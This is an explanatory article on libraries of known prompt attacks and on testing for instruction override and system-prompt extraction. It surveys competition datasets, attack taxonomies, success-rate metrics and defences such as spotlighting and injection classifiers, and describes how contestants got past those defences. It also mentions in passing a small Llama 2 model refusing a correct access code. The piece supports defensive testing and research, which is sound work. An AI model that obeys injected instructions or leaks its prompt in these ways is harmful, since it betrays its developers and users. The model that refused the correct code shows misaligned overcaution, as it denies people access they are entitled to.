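# Libraries of known prompt attacks and their use in testing for context leakage and instruction override

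## System prompts, instruction override and what an attack library contains

A language model application, such as a customer-service chatbot, email assistant or coding agent, sends text to a large language model and uses the reply. Most of these applications open each conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or the model's provider writes and the user normally does not see. Over the past few years, users and researchers have found many wordings that lead a model to disregard those instructions or repeat them to someone who should not have them. An attack library is a maintained collection of such wordings, with labels, sources and usually some means of running and scoring them. Developers and security researchers run a library against an application to learn how often each kind of attack succeeds.

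### How an application assembles its context

The context is everything the model reads when it answers. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write it as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩ in *SoK*, a survey and classification of prompt injection attacks. Here s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is the outside data (retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages and stored memories).

For example, a developer might write a system prompt telling a recipe assistant to help with cooking and avoid other subjects. When a user asks for a lentil soup recipe, the application fetches two recipe pages from the web. It joins the system prompt, the user's request and the pages into one text, with markers showing each piece's role, and sends it to the model. The developer intends the model to follow the system prompt and the request, and to treat the pages purely as information.

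Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, describe role labels as conventions with no architectural separation behind them. The model processes a single stream of tokens (words or pieces of words), and any token can affect what it writes next. An ordinary program can check a user's permissions before it opens a file, whatever the request says. A language model has no equivalent step, so it has to infer from the text which parts carry authority, and it can infer wrongly. Some of the research that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite attributes these errors to role confusion, in which a model judges where a passage came from by how it sounds and gives too little weight to its label. The model may then give a sentence on a recipe page the priority of a developer's instruction because it sounds like one.

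### The order of authority that vendors intend

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nothing can override them. System messages, which only OpenAI can write, come next, followed by developer messages, user messages and finally guidelines, which are defaults that the circumstances of a conversation can displace. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier replies have no authority. The everyday term "system prompt" covers both OpenAI's system messages and developer messages. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the scheme as a fairly small set of fixed rules and a larger set of adjustable defaults.

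To apply the ranking, the model should first collect every instruction in the context that might be relevant and give each one the authority of the message that contains it. It should then drop any that conflict with a higher instruction, and any that a later message at the same level replaces. It should ignore instructions in text without authority unless a higher instruction gives that text some. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature usually wants it to follow the project's README file, so the model cannot disregard every instruction it finds in a file and has to judge which ones the user would want followed.

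Other vendors intend something similar. Damianakis and Psounis condense several companies' documents into one set of tiers, with the model maker's hard rules at the top and retrieved material at the bottom. They caution that the result is not a standard. Vendors disagree, for instance, about how much a model should trust its own earlier turns.

Developers train models to behave this way, but training can fall short. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the specification. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues note that training on conflicting instructions makes models more robust but does not give them a built-in division between instructions and data. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that prompt injection can be contained but not, in practice, solved. OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have both said so publicly since late 2025.

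### Injection, override, extraction and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text from a less trusted source that the model follows against the instructions of the application or its user. Suppose the user of the recipe assistant asks for the latest sports news. The *Model Spec* includes this case, and in its recommended reply the assistant says that its field is cooking and offers to help find a recipe. If the assistant reports the sports news instead, that is an instruction override. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues formalize this as an application with an original task t<sub>o</sub> and a different task t<sub>i</sub> that someone supplies. The injection succeeds if the model completes t<sub>i</sub> in place of t<sub>o</sub>. The injected task need not be harmful, so a tester can measure override with requests about football or cheesecake.

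The request for sports news was a direct injection because it arrived in the user's own message. The same words in one of the recipe pages that the application fetched would have been an indirect injection, since the two types differ only in channel. Indirect cases are often easier to judge because a web page has no authority to give instructions. A user has some authority, so whether a direct request counts as an injection depends on what the system prompt forbids. A recipe assistant has not failed by talking about football if its developer never restricted its subject.

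Suppose the user now asks the recipe assistant what its instructions are. Under OpenAI's default, the model may describe its identity, capabilities and tools, but should keep the text and full details of system and developer messages private, much as an employee might answer questions from a training manual without handing it over. The rule also covers paraphrases and outlines that would let someone reconstruct the original. Prompt extraction, or prompt leakage, therefore includes disclosing the substance of a prompt as well as its exact words. It can happen without any visible conflict, because a model may reveal a secret while answering an innocent-looking request. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret.

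A jailbreak attacks the model's own safety training to obtain content the model learned to refuse. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues treat jailbreaking as a subset of injection, whereas Damianakis and Psounis hold that the two only partly overlap. On their account, an injection needs an application's or a user's instructions to override, so a forbidden request sent to a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak. Getting the recipe assistant to give sports news is an injection that breaks no safety rule. The second view is more useful for testing applications, because a model that refuses every dangerous request may still reveal its system prompt to anyone who asks, and a test that never supplies a system prompt cannot detect this.

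### Goal hijacking and prompt leaking

The division by outcome goes back to *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), a workshop paper about GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model. The paper covers two attacks, goal hijacking and prompt leaking, which correspond to instruction override and prompt extraction. Its software, *PromptInject*, has a page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The diagram there shows an application prompt that asks the model to correct a text into standard English, with a slot for the user's text. Both attacks use the slot to change the goal of the prompt. In goal hijacking, the new goal is to print a string the attacker chooses, and in prompt leaking, it is to print the application prompt.

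Perez and Ribeiro's framework, PromptInject, builds attacks from interchangeable parts, including an instruction to ignore what came before, a delimiter (a run of characters that sets the inserted text apart), and the string the model should print. The software varies these parts and the model settings, and counts how often the attacks succeed. Across 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples, success rates reached 58.6% for hijacking with a hostile target string and 23.6% for leaking. The choice of parts clearly affected the results. The hijacking rate was 43.6% without a delimiter and 70.0% with a harmless target string. Three wordings of the leaking attack succeeded 2.9%, 12.1% and 23.6% of the time, so a test using only the first would have suggested that GPT-3 hardly ever leaked.

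The percentages are now out of date. Perez and Ribeiro also concluded that more capable models were more vulnerable, but five versions of GPT-3 are weak evidence for that, especially as the rates did not rise steadily from the smallest version to the largest. Their method has lasted better. They kept the application fixed, changed one component of the attack, and counted how often it succeeded. garak, a scanner that tests language models for weaknesses, still includes PromptInject among its tests.

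### One record in a library

An attack library is a collection of records. Libraries differ in what they store, but a useful record has at least the five parts below. The example record is for an indirect test of the recipe assistant.

| Part | What it holds | Entry for the recipe test |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The reusable wording, with a gap for the request | A note to the reader at the foot of a recipe, with a gap |
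| Payload | The particular request that fills the gap | Add one sentence about football |
| Category | How the text works, how it arrives, what it seeks | Plain added instruction; indirect; override |
| Source | Where the text came from | Written by the test team |
| Success label | What happened, under which conditions | Failed once against the March version |

Separating template from payload lets a tester keep the wording and change the request, or the reverse. It also helps avoid misleading counts. Agent Security Bench, one of the public datasets that Damianakis and Psounis examined, contributes 2,000 templates to their collection, but these are just five wrappers combined with the names of 400 tools.

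Category is the least settled part of a library entry. A label may describe an attack's construction, delivery channel or goal, and many datasets mix the three. Damianakis and Psounis found more than twenty public datasets with incompatible vocabularies. Their own scheme sorts attacks into six classes by construction alone and leaves channel and goal to other fields. Each record in PICorpus, the collection they assembled, has ten fields. These include the original dataset and its technique label, the application environment, direct or indirect placement, whether a person or an algorithm wrote the text, and a flag for texts that they could not split into template and payload.

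A text's presence in an attack library often shows little more than that somebody tried it. Many records have no success label. Where competition organisers released results, Damianakis and Psounis counted 4,381 successes among 196,196 distinct entries, or 2.2%. A success label records only what a text did to one model behind one set of defences, and the same text may fail elsewhere.

### Three ways of combining techniques

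A technique is one recognisable way of building an attack, such as a false claim of authority or an encoded request. Attack chaining means using several techniques together, and the term covers three different practices.

A compound attack combines two or more techniques in a single message. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), a paper about a public prompt hacking competition, describes the simplest case. A "simple instruction attack" is a bare request, and a "context ignoring attack" adds an instruction to disregard the model's other instructions. The two parts have different functions, and a reader can identify each in the text.

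Attackers can also spread techniques over several turns of a conversation. A user of the recipe assistant might begin by asking about snacks for match day and gradually move on to the match, so that no single message looks far out of place. Damianakis and Psounis regard this gradual attack as an appeal to commitment, in which earlier agreement becomes a reason for the next step. They treat the sequence of turns as part of delivery and label each turn separately. A library that stores only single messages loses the order of the turns, which is much of what made the attack work.

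The third practice applies transformations to a finished text. A program might translate a request, encode it, or do one and then the other, changing the wording or form but not the meaning. The techniques in a compound attack usually occupy different words, but a transformation rewrites words that are already part of another technique, so Damianakis and Psounis have their annotators decode hidden text before they look for anything else. When a program does both, translation has to come before encoding, because only the translator needs readable input.

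Transformations also enlarge a test set quickly. Ten templates and four transformations give 170 tests: 10 plain texts, 40 with one transformation and 120 with two different transformations in sequence. The transformed texts add no new ideas about how to persuade a model.

### Attack success rate

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated test for success. The test matters as much as the percentage. For override, it can be as simple as checking whether the reply contains a sentence about football. Extraction requires ground truth, meaning the real system prompt or a secret planted in it, because a model may invent plausible instructions. A test that accepts only exact matches will also miss a faithful paraphrase. Reports should also state what counts as one attempt, because a compound attack is a single message, while an attack over several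 turns is a whole conversation.

Suppose a tester sends the recipe assistant 20 different off-topic requests, five times each, and the assistant goes along with 10 of the 100 attempts. The per-attempt rate is 10%. Damianakis and Psounis call the share of requests that succeeded at least once the per-instance rate. If the ten successes fell on ten different requests, the per-instance rate is 50%. If two requests succeeded all five times, it is 10%. The per-attempt rate is the same in both cases, but in the first the weakness is spread across many requests, while in the second it is limited to two that a developer could investigate.

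An attacker usually needs only one success. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the probability p that a given attack succeeds, together with the number of tries it takes, roughly 1/p. If tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k of them is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

With p = 0.1, the chance of at least one success is 41% after five tries, 65% after ten and 95% after 29. The paper describes 1/p as the average number of prompts for an almost certain success, which overstates the chance of success. Ten tries is the average wait for a first success, and about a third of attackers would still not have succeeded by then.

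Independence is a strong assumption. A model's output is partly random, so the same message can fail once and succeed later, which Perez and Ribeiro saw as an advantage for patient attackers. But if the model has only two specific holes, repeating the other eighteen requests might never work. The formula is safest for repeated tries of one text whose success rate the tester has measured.

A library's average success rate can also hide its most effective entry. Twenty templates with a mean success rate of 10% might include one that works 60% of the time and nineteen that work about 7% of the time, and an attacker who knows this will use the strongest. Damianakis and Psounis formally define the adversary as looking for the text with the highest probability of success. Static testing, which replays a fixed list, can find that text only if it is already on the list. Adaptive testing uses earlier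 answers to change the next attempt, so it can try text that is not on the list. From preliminary experiments with an adaptive attacker, Damianakis and Psounis conclude that testing against a fixed set of injections understates how exposed a system is.

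## Attacks collected in public competitions

Games and contests add to attack libraries by inviting many people to invent attacks. The organisers set up a target, choose a goal that a program can check, and keep every attempt. Tensor Trust and HackAPrompt did this in 2023, and LLMail-Inject did too, with a dataset released in 2025. All three produced hundreds of thousands of records, but the records differ in the details they include about each attack, and most are of failed attempts.

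### A game of attack and defence

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins et al., 2024) describes an online game that imitates a bank. Each player protects an account with an opening prompt, a secret access code and a closing prompt. When someone enters the code between the two prompts, a language model must reply "access granted", and the game does not save a defence that fails this check. An attacker chooses another player's account and enters text between the prompts without seeing them or the code. If the model grants access, the attacker takes part of the defender's balance; otherwise, the defender earns a small reward.

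The access code keeps the game close to a real application. Without it, a defender could win by telling the model to refuse everyone, which would make a real application useless. Defenders often wrote the code into their prompts, so an attacker could also get in by making the model reveal the prompt and then entering the code. The game therefore collected both prompt extraction attacks and instruction override attacks, which Toyer and colleagues call hijacking.

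The release contains 563,349 attacks and 118,377 defences, of which 294,680 attack texts and 95,706 defences are distinct. Each attack record gives the attacker, the target defence, the text, the model's reply, the result, both players' balances and the time. Researchers can use the player identifiers and times to reconstruct everything one player tried against one account.

The result field marks an attack as successful only if the model grants access. A text that extracts the access code therefore looks like a failure, and the success appears in the next record, where the attacker types the code. Filtering the raw data by success will remove many of the best extraction attacks and keep ordinary logins with stolen codes.

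### From raw attempts to two benchmarks

Toyer and colleagues built separate benchmarks for hijacking and extraction, using the first 127,000 attacks and 46,000 defences, all of which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Tensor Trust started with 39,371 unique defences. It dropped near-duplicates and defences with long access codes, which often worked as attacks in their own right. It then kept the 3,839 defences whose code worked on at least two of three reference models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant 1.2 and PaLM 2). For hijacking, it selected texts that had opened at least one account without containing its code, and discarded any that players had tried on only one account. It paired the remaining 1,586 candidates with defences at random, kept the pairs in which the attack succeeded against at least two reference models, and removed unsuitable pairs by hand. The final hijacking benchmark has 775 pairs.

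For extraction, a text became a candidate if the model's reply contained the exact access code, or if the attacker entered the correct code immediately afterwards. The second test catches replies that only hinted at the code. The two tests together produced 2,326 candidates, which similar pairing and checking reduced to 569 samples. The benchmark's scoring counts a leak only when the code appears word for word.

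Both benchmarks report how often a model resists the attacks and how often it still accepts the real code. The second figure shows which models resist by refusing everything. A small Llama 2 model once rejected a correct code on the grounds that it would be unethical to deny someone access over a single answer. The benchmarks include only pairs that had already fooled at least two of the three reference models, so those models were bound to score badly, and comparisons with them favour other models.

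To identify players' strategies, Toyer and colleagues ran a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share, on 3,912 successful attacks. They inspected its 41 topics and merged them into 16 strategies, including direct requests, claims that the preceding text was mistaken, role-play, requests for code and long runs of a single character. They describe the counts as very rough. Players often combined strategies, and because they could see the attacks made on their own accounts, they copied the ones that worked. Direct requests were common at first. Later, one role-play spread through the game, followed by a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo handled badly.

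### HackAPrompt's levels and techniques

HackAPrompt gave all competitors the same ten challenges. According to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries competed for prizes worth $37,500. Each challenge was a prompt template for an ordinary task, such as translation or story writing, with a gap for the competitor's text. Competitors had to make the model print an exact phrase or reveal a key hidden in the template. They could read the template and choose among GPT-3, ChatGPT and FLAN-T5-XXL.

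Changes to the template and restrictions on the input made the levels harder. Some levels filtered out certain words. One put a backslash before every character, which made the text hard for the model to read, and the last accepted only emoji. Competitors solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, but nobody solved the emoji level.

The HackAPrompt release has two datasets. The playground dataset holds 560,161 anonymous trials from the contest's test page, of which 7.7% succeeded. The submissions dataset holds 41,596 prompts that competitors entered for the leaderboard, of which 83.2% succeeded. Both cover the same challenges and models. The submissions succeeded more often because people experimented in the playground and then submitted what had worked, so the success rate of HackAPrompt attacks depends on which dataset a researcher uses.

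The paper also lists 29 techniques. It merges overlapping names from earlier research, adds attacks seen in the contest, and breaks each technique into parts. The resulting diagram has two kinds of link. The first shows that one technique is a kind of another, as misspelling is a kind of obfuscation. The second shows that one technique is part of another. For example, a "special case" attack, which presents itself as an exception to the rules, contains a simple instruction. The second kind is useful for studying how techniques are combined.

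The compound instructions category covers any attack with two or more instructions. Almost every attack in the two datasets belongs to it, so the label does little to distinguish one attack from another. It is also broader than the category of compound attacks, which combine separate techniques. For example, a competitor who asks for the target phrase and adds that it should have no full stop has given two instructions, but the second only makes the output match the required string.

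The frequencies of the techniques are uncertain. GPT-4 labelled a sample of 1,000 prompts and agreed with the authors' labels about 75% of the time. The paper's text and its chart caption name different techniques as the most common after simple and compound instructions. Damianakis and Psounis point out that the list has no class for social engineering, which became prominent in LLMail-Inject.

### An email assistant behind defences

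*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested indirect injection against a simulated assistant that could answer questions about a user's email and send messages. A contestant wrote one email to the user. The simulated user then made a fixed request, such as a summary of recent messages, and the assistant read the relevant emails and replied. The contestant succeeded if the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address, which the user never asked it to do. Contestants could see which stages of the attack had worked, but not the assistant's reply.

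The contest had four levels. In the first, the assistant read two emails, including the contestant's, and in the second it read ten. In the third, the assistant searched for emails on a topic, and the model read the contestant's email only if it ranked among the ten most relevant. The fourth added data theft by requiring the outgoing message to also contain a profit forecast from another email.

Contestants also had to get past defences. Spotlighting marks outside text, for instance by replacing the spaces between words with a special string, and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Prompt Shield is a Microsoft classifier that looks for injections. TaskTracker compares a model's internal activations before and after it reads the emails for signs that its task has changed. An "LLM judge" is a language model instructed to flag injections. A fifth set-up combined all four. The organisers,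 most of them from Microsoft, explained how each defence worked but withheld the system prompt, the exact markers and the tool's name. There were 40 sub-levels, one for each combination of four levels, five set-ups and two models (Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini).

The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions. For a second phase in March and April 2025, the organisers kept the two simpler levels, strengthened the defences and added a blocklist. The blocklist covered sentences too similar to those in successful first-phase attacks, so contestants had to find new wordings. To decide what counted as too similar, the organisers had a language model paraphrase the earlier sentences and measured how far the paraphrases lay from each original. Contestants made another 90,916 submissions, and none defeated GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. Because the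 organisers changed several defences at once, the results cannot show how much each change contributed.

The 461,640 submissions came from 839 people and contained 208,095 distinct prompts. Each submission has five flags, which show whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether the email escaped detection, whether the assistant called the tool, whether the address was right and whether the content was right. In the first phase, about 180,000 submissions reached the model and escaped detection. The assistant called the tool for 7,200 of these, and the address and content were both right in about 3,000, less than 1% of all submissions. A defence detected another 183,000, and the assistant called the tool for 34,000 of them. The assistant thus called the tool for about 4% of undetected emails and 19% of detected ones, so the wordings that most influenced the model were often the easiest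 to detect.

### Twelve families from successful entries

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 successful second-phase attacks in batches of ten. With each batch, the model revised a list of techniques and a prompt for generating new attacks. The final list has 12 families, which fall roughly into four groups by mechanism:

- **False sources and records:** authority spoofing, policy or runtime spoofing, and forged summaries.
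- **Structure and format:** parser and boundary attacks, tool-schema mimicry, and sparse structured content.
- **Reasons and context:** social pressure, task laundering (presenting the injected task as part of legitimate work), and contextual lookup.
- **Disguise and packaging:** obfuscation, meta-prompt packaging, and simulation or anti-forensics.

The grouping is only meant to make the list easier to read, since several families could go under more than one heading. Nobody checked the families by hand, and the 208,095 prompts aren't labelled by family, so the list can't be used to tell how common each one is. To test the list, GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new prompts from it. Ninety of them (18%) made GPT-5.4-mini send the unauthorised email, and ten (2%) worked on GPT-5.2. The families can therefore produce working attacks, but GPT-5.4 had no feedback from either target model, so these rates don't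 measure how vulnerable the models would be to a persistent attacker.

### What each contest recorded

| | Tensor Trust | HackAPrompt | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Direct | Direct | Indirect, by email |
| Goal | Gain access, with or without the code | Print an exact phrase or reveal a key | Make the assistant send a set message |
| What attackers saw | The model's reply | The template and the reply | Which stages had worked |
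| Size of release | 563,349 attacks; 118,377 defences | 560,161 trials; 41,596 entries | 461,640 submissions; 208,095 distinct prompts |
| Result | Access granted or denied | Correct output or not | Five flags, one for each stage |
| Origin | Player and time | Anonymous in the playground | Team and time |
| Techniques | 16 strategies from a sample | 29 techniques; GPT-4 labelled a sample | Three broad categories; 12 families, not applied to the records |

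LLMail-Inject gives the most detail on why an attempt failed. It uses different flags for an email that never reached the model and one that the model read and ignored, whereas a single success field would record both simply as failures. Tensor Trust is the only one of the three in which players wrote the defences, so it can show how people try to protect the prompts they write. HackAPrompt makes techniques easier to compare because everyone attacked the same ten templates.

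### Why a submission is not necessarily an attack

Damianakis and Psounis calculated a 2.2% success rate for competition data by combining two contests. In LLMail-Inject, 2,027 of 148,514 distinct entries succeeded (1.4%). In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on machine learning security, teams wrote defences to protect a secret in a system prompt and attacked other teams' defences. There, 2,354 of 47,682 distinct entries succeeded (4.9%).

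These rates depend on the definition of success. The LLMail-Inject organisers count about 3,000 distinct prompts that evaded the defences and triggered the tool, again about 1.4% of their larger total. About 29,000 prompts, or 14%, triggered the tool whether or not they were detected.

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 distinct entries at random from the two contests and runs them against a new application. About 22 of them will have worked in their own contest. If ten entries succeed against the new application, the overall attack success rate is 1%. But if those ten are all among the 22, the success rate for previously successful attacks is 45%, and the overall rate is low mostly because it includes the 978 entries that failed in their own contest. A tester should therefore report the results for the two groups separately.

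Some entries were not attacks. Some contestants sent harmless texts to see how a defence reacted, and others typed greetings. In LLMail-Inject, a language model labelled about 12,000 distinct prompts as containing no injection and another 38,000 as unclear, a category that includes social engineering. The organisers checked 200 labels by hand and agreed with 198.

Mislabelled entries do more harm when they become training data. Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, treated HackAPrompt playground inputs as malicious after removing duplicates, levels above 8, very short inputs and non-English characters. They also replaced the contest's target word with random strings, so that a classifier could not succeed just by spotting it. The replacement was sensible, but the minimum length removes very short attacks, such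 as the two-token inputs that several HackAPrompt teams used to extract a hidden key. Removing non-English characters also damages attacks that rely on translation.

The harmless half of the dataset came from sentences in Wikipedia articles. Most contest entries are commands and most Wikipedia sentences are statements, so a classifier could separate the two without learning much about injection. This is a serious weakness for an email assistant because real emails are full of legitimate instructions.

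An attack that failed in a competition may still work against another application. In LLMail-Inject, 34,000 submissions triggered the tool but failed because a defence detected them, and an application without that defence might have been vulnerable. The 29,000 tool-triggering prompts are a better choice than the full collection for testing a model on its own, while the 3,000 that also escaped detection are more useful for testing a new detector.

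### How contests shape their data

Competitors tailor their attacks to the competition's rules. In HackAPrompt, ChatGPT often printed the target phrase and then kept talking, which did not count as a success. One team padded its input with thousands of tokens so that the model had room for only a few more. This "context overflow" attack helped satisfy the exact-match rule, but it would matter much less to someone who wanted to change an assistant's behaviour and did not mind extra words. The scoring also penalised long prompts, doubled the points for ChatGPT and offered a separate prize for FLAN-T5-XXL. Competitors made 276,506 playground attempts on ChatGPT and 227,801 on FLAN-T5-XXL, but only 55,854 on GPT-3, so the number of attacks on a model partly reflects the prizes.

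LLMail-Inject had a more realistic goal, but almost all its attacks try to make an assistant send one email. To test how far this limits their use, Abdelnabi and colleagues moved the attacks into a simple coding agent with a different system prompt. There, 37% worked on GPT-4o, compared with 58% in the email setting. The coding agent still had an email tool, so this test changed the setting more than the goal. After a language model rewrote successful attacks for other goals, 28% triggered an unwanted file upload and 45% deleted a calendar entry.

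Attacks from Tensor Trust transferred less consistently. Toyer and colleagues tried three promising attacks on three commercial chatbots, using ten phrasings of a joke request that the chatbots normally refused. One attack worked reliably, and the other two did no better than irrelevant text. The researchers also looked for applications whose system prompts they could override and found that most took little effort, so the elaborate attacks that won games were often unnecessary outside them at the time.

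Competition datasets also contain many repeated attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cut the SaTML data from 131,637 submissions to 47,682 by removing exact duplicates. LLMail-Inject contestants sent the same email to several sub-levels, and the organisers allowed repeats because Phi-3's answers varied. Removing exact duplicates does not catch reworded attacks. One leading LLMail-Inject team found a structure that worked and had a language model write new versions of it, and about one in every 10 to 15 succeeded. Such entries also make it less accurate to describe the dataset as human-written.

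The organisers argue that the collection is diverse. They sorted it into 500 clusters and found between 1,000 and 3,000 prompts in each of the 20 largest. No single wording dominates, but those 20 clusters hold between 10% and 29% of the data, and the number of clusters is a poor guide to the number of separate ideas. Damianakis and Psounis left LLMail-Inject out of their main frequency counts because its near-duplicates would have dominated them. Repetition also inflates detectors' scores if versions of one attack appear in both the training and the test data. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting the data by team and phase, which reduces the overlap.

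Labels recording which attacks succeeded go out of date quickly, as newer models replace the ones contestants attacked. When the HackAPrompt organisers reran successful ChatGPT prompts on a later version of ChatGPT, many no longer worked. They also found at least 6,000 prompts that worked only some of the time. Some LLMail-Inject attacks still worked on newer models, with success rates of 58% on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and about 23% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. These rates presumably refer to attacks that had already worked, since only about one in nine first-phase submissions triggered the tool in the contest.

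Contests supply more variety than a small research team could easily produce. WASP, a benchmark for web agents, has only two templates, whereas many entries to the LLMail-Inject contest read like ordinary office email, with a plausible reason for the request and no obvious command to an AI. Damianakis and Psounis found that contestants also used disguise and social engineering much more than curated benchmarks do. Fewer than 5% of attacks from earlier benchmarks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, compared with 32% of those from LLMail-Inject. Part of the gap may exist because the LLMail-Inject attacks were chosen from those that had already succeeded, but the earlier benchmarks had still missed attacks that worked.

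The other advantage is that a program verified the results by checking whether the model had printed the phrase, accepted the attacker or sent the email. A success label therefore does not depend on anyone's opinion of how dangerous a text looks. This is one reason later tests have borrowed from contests, including Raccoon, a test of prompt extraction that reuses contest categories. A contest's fixed goal also makes it easy to rerun an old attack on a current model and score the result.

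## PICorpus and PIAtlas, a merged collection and its categories

Tensor Trust's 16 strategies, HackAPrompt's 29 techniques and LLMail-Inject's 12 families all describe how people write attacks, but they use different categories, so readers cannot tell from the labels alone whether two contests collected the same kinds of attack. In October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis released two resources that make such comparisons easier. PICorpus merges twenty public datasets, and PIAtlas is a set of categories based on how an attack's author built the text.

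### From twenty datasets to 444,498 attacks

Damianakis and Psounis surveyed datasets from January 2022 to May 2026 and kept twenty. Each had to be publicly downloadable under the MIT licence, which allows redistribution as long as the licence notice stays attached. Each also had to label its attacks, at least as "attack" or "not an attack", and contain prompt injections that the researchers could separate from other material. Five of the twenty cover injection in general, five cover documents, web pages and email, six cover agents that use tools, and four come from public competitions. The twenty do not include Tensor Trust or HackAPrompt, although the researchers do examine the categories used in both.

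The researchers then converted everything to the ten-field record format and removed exact duplicates. They compared only the templates where a dataset already marked the payload, and the whole text elsewhere. Two recipe notes that differ only in asking for football or cheesecake would therefore count once if their dataset marked the payload. The comparison was byte for byte, so notes that differ by a single space would both be kept. When two datasets contained the same text, the researchers generally kept the copy from the curated or human-written source.

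This step cut 868,374 records to 444,498, a reduction of 49%. About 95% of the duplicates came from two sources, the SaTML contest and the data behind the TaskTracker detector, which shrank from 321,888 rows to 4,190. A further pass over the remaining texts found 63,529 reusable templates, of which 58,866 came from LLMail-Inject and 4,663 from all other sources.

The four competition datasets, which consist mainly of what contest players typed, supply 94% of PICorpus's records. Half of all the records come from Gandalf and Mosscap, two password games from the company Lakera, and some of the Mosscap entries are not attacks. For a tester who wants varied attacks, the 4,663 templates are a better guide to PICorpus's size than the 444,498 instructions.

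### Six parts of an injected text

PIAtlas bases its categories on a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognises an instruction and ranks it against others, weighs any reasons for complying, judges the request in its situation, and chooses a form of response. Damianakis and Psounis offer this as a description of behaviour and do not claim that a model contains six matching components. Each step depends on a different part of the text, and an attacker can change any one part while keeping the same request. The six parts give the six classes, which divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

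| Class | Part of the text it changes | Why the change can work | Defences aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Training teaches models to follow instructions, and they separate instructions from data poorly | Training on the order of authority; detecting a change of task |
| Structural spoofing | Its apparent source | Models trust the formatting that marks who is speaking | Marking outside text; keeping instructions and data in separate structures |
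| Obfuscation | Its legibility | Models can read disguised text that many checks miss | Decoding text before checking it; filters for encoded or unusual text |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Models pick up human responses to pressure, and training makes them helpful | Training against persuasion; verifying authority outside the prompt |
| Scenario framing | The situation | Good behaviour is tied to the assistant role, and models can play other roles | Training for consistent behaviour across scenarios; limits on personas |
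| Output coercion | The form of the response | A model that has begun to comply tends to continue | Checking outputs; restricting pre-written openings; validating formats |

If a note at the foot of a recipe simply asks for a sentence about football, it belongs only to the instruction manipulation category. Its author could keep the request but format the note like a developer's message (structural spoofing), encode it (obfuscation), mention a sponsor's wishes (social engineering), cast the assistant as a sports commentator (scenario framing), or dictate how the reply begins (output coercion). A filter that decodes text before checking it would help with the encoded version but do little against the one that mentions a sponsor.

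A label applies to the shortest stretch of text that changes one of the six parts, so a single attack can have several labels. Short rules cover the common borderline cases. For example, a claim of authority is social engineering if the attacker makes it in prose and structural spoofing if it is made through formatting. An attacker who claims a role is using social engineering, while one who gives the model a role is using scenario framing.

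Annotators consider instruction manipulation last. Every injection contains an instruction, so any text that passes none of the other five tests goes into this class. Instruction manipulation is therefore partly a default category, which is one reason it appears in nearly every record.

### Why delivery, goal and search method stay separate

PIAtlas leaves out delivery, goal and search method, which many other schemes mix with construction. Delivery is how the text reaches the model, including its channel, its placement and the order of turns in a conversation. The goal is what the attacker wants, such as a copy of the system prompt. The search method is how the attacker found the wording, whether by hand or with an optimisation program.

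PICorpus stores an attack's delivery in separate fields from its construction, so a tester can hold the construction fixed and vary the channel, or the reverse. If a library gave "email attack" and "role-play attack" as alternative categories, a role-play attack sent by email would fit both, and nobody could tell from the totals how common role-play was.

The boundary between delivery and obfuscation depends on what the model receives. Text hidden from people in a web page's code comments still reaches the model as ordinary text, so the hiding counts as delivery. Invisible characters in the model's input change the text itself, so they count as obfuscation. PIAtlas leaves out the order of turns, which keeps the classes tidy but prevents it from describing everything that makes a multi-turn attack effective.

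### Labelling 8,663 templates

PIAtlas labels cover only a small part of PICorpus. Damianakis and Psounis labelled two groups of templates, which they call curated and adaptive. The curated group is all 4,663 templates from outside the LLMail-Inject contest. The adaptive group is 4,000 templates from the contest's first phase, named adaptive because contestants adjusted their attacks to defences they knew about. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, read each template with a written guide, listed every technique present and quoted the words that showed it. More than 99.5% of the quotations match the template exactly.

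To check the model's labels, the first author, Damianakis, labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers or the source datasets. Measured against these human labels, the model's F1 score was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is perfect agreement. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that Damianakis also gave with the share of Damianakis's labels that the model also gave.

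Agreement on whole templates was lower, because one extra or missing label makes two sets differ. The model and Damianakis gave the same full set of classes to 87% of the templates, but the same set of techniques to only 56%. The class totals are therefore fairly dependable, but the count for a single technique could be noticeably inaccurate.

Another weakness of the check is that its only human reader had helped write the categories. The scores show that the model applies the guide much as its author does, but not whether two outsiders would agree with each other.

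### How often techniques occur together

Templates in the curated data commonly combine techniques, but usually only a few. The median template has two classes and three techniques. About 38% of templates have one class, 77% have one or two, and none has more than five classes.

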